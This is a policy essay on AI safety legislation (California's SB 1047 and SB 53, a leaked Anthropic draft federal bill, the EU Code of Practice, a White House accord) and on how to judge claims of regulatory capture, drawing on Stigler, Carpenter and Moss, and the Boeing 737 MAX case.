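Turning companies' promises into law can be useful because a legal duty would stop them from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without the law, competition might push companies to do so. However, a company that expects such a law has a reason to promise less.

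### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have regulated how companies behaved. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

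The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition to SB 1047, while Anthropic proposed amendments. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic wanted legislators to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding what precautions companies should take. That approach gives companies a financial reason to be careful and lets them use what they know to choose precautions, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

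Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. His reasons overlapped with the industry's, which could mean that lobbyists had persuaded him, that the objections were right, or both.

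He then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose their risks and what they do about them, and that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. It also wanted compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and stressed independent evaluation. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill.

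Both sides quoted the report. The bill's sponsors matched SB 53 to the report's recommendations one by one. The trade groups argued against rules based on a company's size, citing the report's warning that a small company can build a dangerous model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown.

The biggest concession to SB 1047's critics came before anyone argued over the details of SB 53. The new bill mostly required companies to publish what they did about catastrophic risk and let them decide what to do. It did not ban releasing a dangerous model. In its letter, Anthropic welcomed this approach and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

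### What changed in the summer of 2025

The table compares the bill in July 2025, including the changes the privacy committee proposed that month, with the text that passed in September.

| Subject | July 2025 | Final law | What people publicly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, for knowingly repeating a dangerous violation | $1 million | Trade groups called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error |
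| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for dealing with serious incidents | Trade groups didn't want the law to define contractors as employees |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | The trade groups' July letter discussed a text without this clause |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Trade groups called the definitions of incidents vague |
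| Risks from in-house use | Published | Confidential summary for the state | Trade groups warned against publishing security details |
| Power to change which companies are covered | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department | Trade groups objected to the attorney general's power |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith | Trade groups wanted to ban only intentional or reckless ones |
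| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million | Trade groups opposed thresholds based on company size |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | The committee's chair questioned the figure of 100 |

The final law cut the maximum fine for the worst repeat offenders but raised it a hundredfold for the most minor offences. The earlier $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly broke the law at least twice in ways that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit was already $1 million for the first such violation, and $10,000 for an accidental violation that endangered nobody. The final law has a single limit of $1 million, although the amount must depend on how serious the violation is. The San Francisco Public Press worked out that $1 million for an incident with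 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life. But the fine is for breaking the disclosure rules, and victims could still sue the company for the harm.

Legislators went further on contractors than the trade groups had asked. The groups feared that calling contractors "employees" in one law would cause confusion about their status in others, so they suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The legislature instead removed contractors from the bill entirely. It also removed a clause that would have banned contracts preventing outside evaluators from reporting to the attorney general.

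The changes that most closely match a public request are the attorney general's loss of power over the law's scope and the exception for good-faith statements. On company size, legislators did the opposite of what the trade groups wanted. The lower casualty figure made the law stricter. It has the clearest public origin of any change in the table, since Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot".

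Nobody outside the negotiations can show who was responsible for most of the other edits. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, weakened the bill on August 29. Dozens more changes appeared on September 5, a week before the Assembly voted. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic had given technical help, and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular edits and why, his office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

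Companies may have asked for the cuts in private. Wiener may also have accepted a weaker text so that Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill, would sign this one. The law would have been the same either way. The committee's phrase "opposition concerns" is good evidence that the industry's objections mattered overall, but it doesn't show which company or group was behind any one change.

### How OpenAI changed its position

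OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It isn't on the committee's list of opponents of SB 53, but it wanted a way to avoid state rules of that kind. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had recently announced it would sign the Code and was already working with CAISI, the federal evaluation office.

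The argument for this was reasonable. Federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information, and the Code is stricter than SB 53 on reporting cybersecurity breaches. But companies would have sent their reports to Brussels, and California would have had to rely on officials there to act. A voluntary agreement with an agency was an even weaker option, because a company negotiates the terms and could choose an agreement that required little.

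The final SB 53 contains a much narrower version of the idea. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a state requirement only if it is at least as strict. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's letter having influenced this provision, though other companies also wanted a national standard.

OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web. It later supported the New York and Illinois laws. On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything.

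On September 9, Lehane endorsed four more California bills. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The others concerned chatbots for young people and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could help persuade Newsom to sign them but couldn't influence the wording.

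Changing one's mind after a serious incident is reasonable, and the August request would have covered OpenAI's worst failure. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, another of SB 53's sponsors, found OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". The journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

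Whatever the motive, a legislator who had followed OpenAI's advice in 2025 would have needed to reverse their position in 2026. The company knew its models better than the legislator did, but that did not make it good at predicting which rules it would soon want.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic had a better record of supporting regulation when it began writing a law of its own. In June 2026 it published a framework calling on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous models, Quartz (2026) reported. The next month, a bipartisan Senate bill stalled over disagreements with the company, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. If the unnamed sources for that account were right, Anthropic wanted to toughen the bill by requiring public disclosure of risks, but it also wanted to weaken it by not giving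 the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The document doesn't name the company, and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated its origin as unverified. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it came from Anthropic and said lawmakers had wanted to see what the company's framework might look like as a bill. The 37-page draft is unfinished, with no findings and several penalties left blank.

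The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That is a tenth of California's threshold. It also has a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days.

Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and tell it about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding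 audits. This is a serious weakness, because a developer could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

The clause on blocking a model caused the most anger. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not suspending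 the model.

This would still help the engineer with the water-supply test more than SB 53, which gives nobody clear power to stop the launch. If an evaluator saw her result and thought the danger imminent, the department could hear about it within three days and ask a judge for an order that lasted well past the launch date. But the department would have to persuade the judge that a simulation proved an imminent danger to more than 50 people. The company's lawyers would say that the simulation was too easy and that the delay would cost $100 million, and the judge would have to consider that cost.

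Cimino defended the clause as a safeguard against abuse. A government that could halt a model at will could also use the threat to punish a company it disliked, and Hashim writes that the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. A short emergency suspension followed by a quick hearing would meet much of both concerns, because the model would be offline while the company waited to make its case.

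Cimino defended the casualty and damage figures by noting that they came from California law. But California, where the figures were a compromise, uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit when the federal government could stop a model under the bill, and a figure that is tolerable for planning and reporting may be far too high for an emergency power.

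Anthropic's draft would pre-empt state rules on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of AI models. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and whistleblowing. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt much the same state safety laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would therefore need another act of Congress, which is hard to defend in a field that changes every few months.

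Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. A congressional office could usefully have copied those provisions.

Within days of the leak, Cimino said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Publication prompted these concessions, which confidential circulation had not. The missing instruction to the judge is easy to overlook in a 37-page document, but lawyers who wanted a stronger law noticed the omission almost immediately.

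### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union gave companies a larger formal part in the drafting than California did, and ended up with stricter reporting rules. The AI Act had already imposed broad duties on developers when the European Commission's AI Office began work on the Code in September 2024. The Office appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The experts published three drafts before the final version, which came out in July 2025, more than two months late.

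AI companies could attend separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access and had weakened the Code. One change they could point to came in the third draft, which moved risks such as large-scale discrimination from the list that every company had to assess to a list that companies only had to consider. The final Code names four risks that all developers of the largest models must assess:

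- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Developers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The change suits companies, since discrimination is common and hard to measure. It also suits people who think the Code should concentrate on catastrophes, who may have included some of the experts. The published drafts show when the wording changed, but not whose argument persuaded the experts.

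Meta also objected to the Code and refused to sign it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Their signatures show that they found the Code acceptable, which is much weaker evidence than a record of compliance. OpenAI soon cited its signature when it requested an exemption from California's rules.

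The EU probably got a stricter text because the AI Act was already law. A company that refused to sign the Code still had to comply with the Act. In California, companies that disliked the draft could hope for no law at all, as had happened the year before. The EU also left a better record. Outsiders could compare each draft with the last and object while there was still time, whereas California's legislators made many of their most important changes in the final two weeks.

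### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments not backed by any such law. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

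The companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before the standards are ready. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but a company that hires one now can't yet ask how strictly the auditor would apply the standards. If the standards are vague, the auditors will have to decide what they mean while taking payment from the companies they are checking, as evaluators would under Anthropic's draft.

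A voluntary accord takes effect quickly. The companies agreed to take on auditors about three months after signing, while the audits in SB 53, which legislators removed, would not have started until 2030. But a company that misses a deadline under the accord doesn't break the law by doing so. A state could perhaps sue if the company told the public it had met the deadline, much as California has sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about its safeguards.

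In the long run, the standards due in January may matter more as a starting point for federal law. SB 53 turned earlier voluntary commitments into legal duties, and a new Congress short of time could do the same with the January standards. It would help if the White House published a draft of them with the companies' comments, so that outsiders could see what the companies had asked for while officials could still change the text.

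## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

If the White House standards turn out weak, critics will probably blame regulatory capture. They may be right, but people use the phrase for almost any rule an industry likes, and AI executives and investors use it against proposals they oppose. To judge such a claim, it helps to know what evidence would prove it wrong.

### George Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can help an industry by giving it money, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would try to keep out competitors.

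One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner that opened. The quota cost each American only about $25 a year, so few people had much reason to organise against it. A comparable AI rule might be a licence to train large models, with conditions that only today's biggest companies could meet.

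*George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed. Stigler also thought that researchers should infer a rule's real purpose from its effects. But effects alone don't prove who was behind a rule, since fire codes would benefit smoke alarm makers even if those companies had no part in writing them.

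### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more evidence. In their view, anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule or an agency should:

- say what the public interest is, in terms that other people can dispute
- show that policy has moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

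The move must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Some famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created America's new railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. A leaked memo in which an AI lobbyist boasts of controlling a senator would have the same weakness.

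The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer it from the statutes Congress has passed. This works fairly well when an agency ignores its own statute, but it doesn't help much with AI, where people mostly disagree about what the statute should say. A reasonable standard for the AI cases below is whether a policy reduces the risk of serious accidents with trade-offs the public would accept. Someone who cares more about cheap AI or fast medical progress could reasonably choose a different one.

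Capture can also be weak or strong. Suppose an AI safety law would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $40 million to follow, for a net gain of $60 million. If companies get it weakened so that it prevents $30 million less harm at the same cost, the public is $30 million better off than with no law. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the weakened law prevents $70 million less harm, the public is $10 million worse off than with no law, and the capture is strong.

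In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter express the difference between strong and weak capture as a formula. If a rule has benefits B, costs K and losses from capture C, capture is strong when B − K − C falls below the smallest net benefit that would justify the rule (zero in this example). They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, but not to abolish it.

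Stigler worried about industries that wanted regulation. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They think it is now probably the more common kind. Fixing a severe case may require a new agency or a new law, since deregulation would give the industry what it wanted.

### Persuasion, compromise and mistakes

Suppose the legislator who asked about the water-supply test drops her plan for compulsory testing after the engineer's company tells her that simulations are misleading. The company benefits, but she could have dropped the plan for any of several reasons.

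If the company is right about simulations, it has persuaded her honestly and the public has gained too. If she still wants the testing rule but gives it up to win votes for the rest of her bill, she has compromised. If she misread the company's letter, she has made a mistake. It may be capture if the company knew the simulation was realistic and hid this from her, or if it threatened to fund her opponent. Even then, a single deception wouldn't meet the test unless part of a pattern.

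Compromise is the hardest of these to tell apart from capture. Legislators make deals because they lack votes, and they may lack votes because an industry has spent years and a lot of money winning over their colleagues. An outsider would need to know why the other members opposed the rule, and nobody outside the negotiations knows that for most of the cuts to SB 53.

### Money, jobs, information and outlook

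Open bribery is probably rare in the United States, but a company can also influence politicians by donating to those who agree with it, or by letting those who disagree know that it will support their opponents. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

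Jobs can give companies influence over regulation without any explicit deal. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it, and a former official who joins one knows whom to call in government. One of the experts recalled that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

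Officials also depend on companies for information. A company can withhold embarrassing test results, or publish only the uses of AI that make it look good. But this dependence can produce rules that favour the industry even if nobody behaves badly. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty, who showed that in very complex fields, honest regulators may have to rely on companies' knowledge on the companies' terms. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

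The last route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who meet the same executives at the same events may come to believe that what is good for the companies is good for the country. Some AI executives encourage this by dismissing outside experts as out of date and arguing that only people who build AI understand it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the companies deliberately promoted it for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

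### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei and his co-authors held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States, with a few in Britain and the EU. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

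| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing rules as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Using the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |
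| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, far more than any other goal.

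The study is a good guide to what informed outsiders were worried about in early 2024, before SB 53 and most of the political spending described below. It can't show how often any of these methods worked. The experts were not a random sample, and the table may have prompted some of their answers.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their 27 mechanisms include activities that aren't necessarily capture, such as hyping a product, breaking copyright law and sponsoring a conference. Breaking the law is a bad way to avoid regulation, but it isn't capture unless the company also changes the law or how officials enforce it. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people who labelled each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles.

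The choice of articles also greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A typical business comment cited about four sources. University comments of the same length cited nearly ten, and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

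So companies don't seem to be overwhelming federal agencies with citations. But an AI company's most valuable information is about its own models, and it can describe those without citing anyone. It can also save its best arguments for private meetings. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments *alone* are an unlikely route to capture, and that seems right.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of letting a company do part of its regulator's job. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing. Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Congress had authorised this system, and the FAA had too few engineers to check every part of an airliner itself.

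The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors in government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The committee called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture" (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA.

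The public interest is easy to identify here because the law requires the FAA to make sure that planes are safe. The FAA approved an unsafe plane, but it is harder to show that Boeing caused this by capturing the agency. Boeing's deception explains part of the failure, but an independent regulator can be deceived too. Delegation was also partly a way for Congress to save money. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), acknowledges that the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

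The best evidence of capture is the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. If managers did this habitually, it is fair to call the FAA captured. The capture was presumably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since passengers were still much safer with the FAA than they would have been with no regulator.

AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors, as the White House accord allows, will create a similar conflict of interest. Outside auditors should be somewhat more independent than Boeing's own employees were. But the FAA could take back the work it had delegated to Boeing, while no American agency has the staff to take over AI audits.

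### Is OpenAI trying to keep out rivals?

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It also asked for compulsory monitoring and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. OpenAI's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

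Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, when it argued against state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

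The request would probably serve the public, because monitoring during evaluations might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It would also give little protection from competitors, because SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with high revenue. A small company that builds products on someone else's model would pay nothing extra. Google and Meta would pay, but they can afford to. The burden would be heaviest for a new company trying to train its first frontier model, which already needs enormous sums for computing.

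Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that big technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, whose incomes AI threatens.

OpenAI's request therefore doesn't meet the test for capture, most simply because it changes no rule. There would be more reason to suspect capture if California lowered its thresholds to cover small developers at OpenAI's urging, or if the law required a monitoring method that only OpenAI sold.

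### Pre-emption and political spending

The campaign to block state AI laws fits the idea of corrosive capture better. Carpenter and Moss say pre-emption was a favourite means of deregulation under President George W. Bush. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to many lenders, which left those lenders with a federal regulator but fewer rules.

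In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC with about $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Birhane and colleagues describe this one's aim as promoting "industry-friendly policies".

Their opponents have money too, some of it from the same industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Roll Call reported that in June Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and ran for Congress in 2026, benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local.

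Carpenter and Moss point out that activists can also capture policy, for instance if they value safety more than the public does. So Anthropic's $20 million deserves the same scrutiny as the super PAC's $100 million. Anthropic would find it easier to show that its policy reduces the risk of accidents, but it could also gain from rules that suit its own way of working.

Companies that want pre-emption say one national standard is better than dozens of conflicting state laws. This is a good argument, and some people who want strict rules accept it. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wanted a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blamed for the Hugging Face attack.

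Whether federal pre-emption of state AI laws moves policy away from the public interest depends on what replaces them. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have left a large gap in regulation. The draft Great American AI Act is harder to condemn because it would set fines of up to $1 million a day, which could soon exceed California's limit of $1 million per violation. But it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that it would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum.

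Industry groups opposed the draft as well, along with civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so it is unlikely that the industry simply wrote the draft for itself. Congress hasn't passed any version of pre-emption either, so the spending has not yet changed federal law. It would look like capture if Congress replaced the state laws with weaker duties and good evidence showed that members had changed their votes because of the spending.

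### From policy research to the companies

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on how to put SB 53 into practice, lists 18 writers and advisers. Its author notes give some of their later jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

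Cuéllar also contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, with a chapter on how public health agencies stay independent of the industries they regulate. He presumably knows the risks of capture better than almost anyone, but they remain because Anthropic gains his contacts and reputation whatever his motives.

There is no sign that these jobs changed the advice. The final SB 53 was weaker in some respects than what Newsom's group had recommended. The notes also disclose the moves, so readers can judge. The companies can reasonably say that they need people who understand regulation, and that there are few of them. Chen's move probably helps the public, since the state badly needs his knowledge. It would be more worrying if he later joined a company whose reports he had reviewed.

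A European example comes closer to meeting the test. Cédric O, a French minister known for criticising the technology industry, went on to co-found the AI company Mistral. According to two experts in Wei's study, he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. The intent and the action are fairly clear, but the final Act still regulates general-purpose models, so he didn't get everything he wanted.

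### Would the usual remedies work?

Publishing officials' contacts with companies, and successive drafts of a law, would make capture easier to prove. If Wiener's office had published each proposed change to SB 53 with the name of whoever had asked for it, outsiders would have to guess much less about who influenced the bill. Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Companies can avoid disclosure by moving a conversation to a dinner, and agencies can publish comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Still, publication takes little effort, and it lets outsiders object to a bad clause before it becomes law.

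Expertise inside government should help prevent capture, because it reduces the need to rely on companies. Cuéllar found that the Food and Drug Administration and two other health agencies had built up their own scientific knowledge, which gave them legitimacy and independence. The federal firearms bureau was much less independent of gun dealers. For AI, this would mean paying enough to hire good engineers and offering them a career that doesn't lead to a job at an AI developer. Letting companies pay for the experts would make government dependent on them again. Wei and colleagues found that the industry already funds some technical staff in Congress, and a former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That may be because experts spot bad ideas, but this explanation is harder to trust when the industry pays them.

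The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992 that public interest groups should have a formal role in regulation. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue as the regulator. It would then know enough to notice if the regulator went easy on a developer. Choosing the group is difficult, because it might have extreme views, depend on a company's donations, or leak details of how a model escaped. California could start by letting two or three groups with different views read incident reports under a duty of confidentiality, with technical secrets removed. Civil society groups would probably have something useful to add, since their comments already cite more evidence than those from businesses.

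A waiting period bars officials, for a year or two, say, from joining a company they have regulated. It gives them less reason to do the company favours, because any job they get in return comes later and is less certain. But it also discourages good people from working in government, especially in AI, where two years is a long time. A narrow ban seems best. An official who reviewed OpenAI's incident reports could be barred from working for OpenAI or lobbying her old office, but not from joining a university or a company she had never dealt with. A waiting period would not have affected Cuéllar or Ball, who weren't regulators when they worked on the Carnegie report. For think tanks, prompt disclosure is probably the most one can ask.

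Review clauses require legislators to look at a law again after a set time. They help to correct mistakes, and a company that won a favour once has to defend it again. But they also give companies another chance to weaken a good rule, perhaps when the public has stopped paying attention. The default if legislators do nothing therefore matters a great deal. The draft federal bill sets the right default for pre-emption, which would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Duties to report incidents should instead continue unless legislators vote to change them. Reviews should also cover cases in which an agency failed to act, as two contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book propose for federal agencies, because corrosive capture often involves inaction.

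### Whistleblowing when the regulator is captured

Whistleblowers can supply the evidence that claims of capture usually lack. An employee may have seen an email in which managers decided to hide a test from a legislator or promise an official a job. But AI whistleblowing laws don't protect people merely for exposing lobbying, because most lobbying is legal. Under California law, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the email revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

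Government staff can also expose capture. An FAA engineer whose managers overruled her to please Boeing could have gone to the inspector general or Congress, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people like her. The equivalent for AI would be an official in California's Office of Emergency Services who thought his superiors were ignoring incident reports to help a company.

Protection from retaliation isn't enough if the agency that receives a report is captured. Suppose the engineer with the water-supply test sends her report to an office whose head hopes to work for her employer. The office could file the report and do nothing, or let the company find out who sent it, and she might end up worse off than if she hadn't reported.

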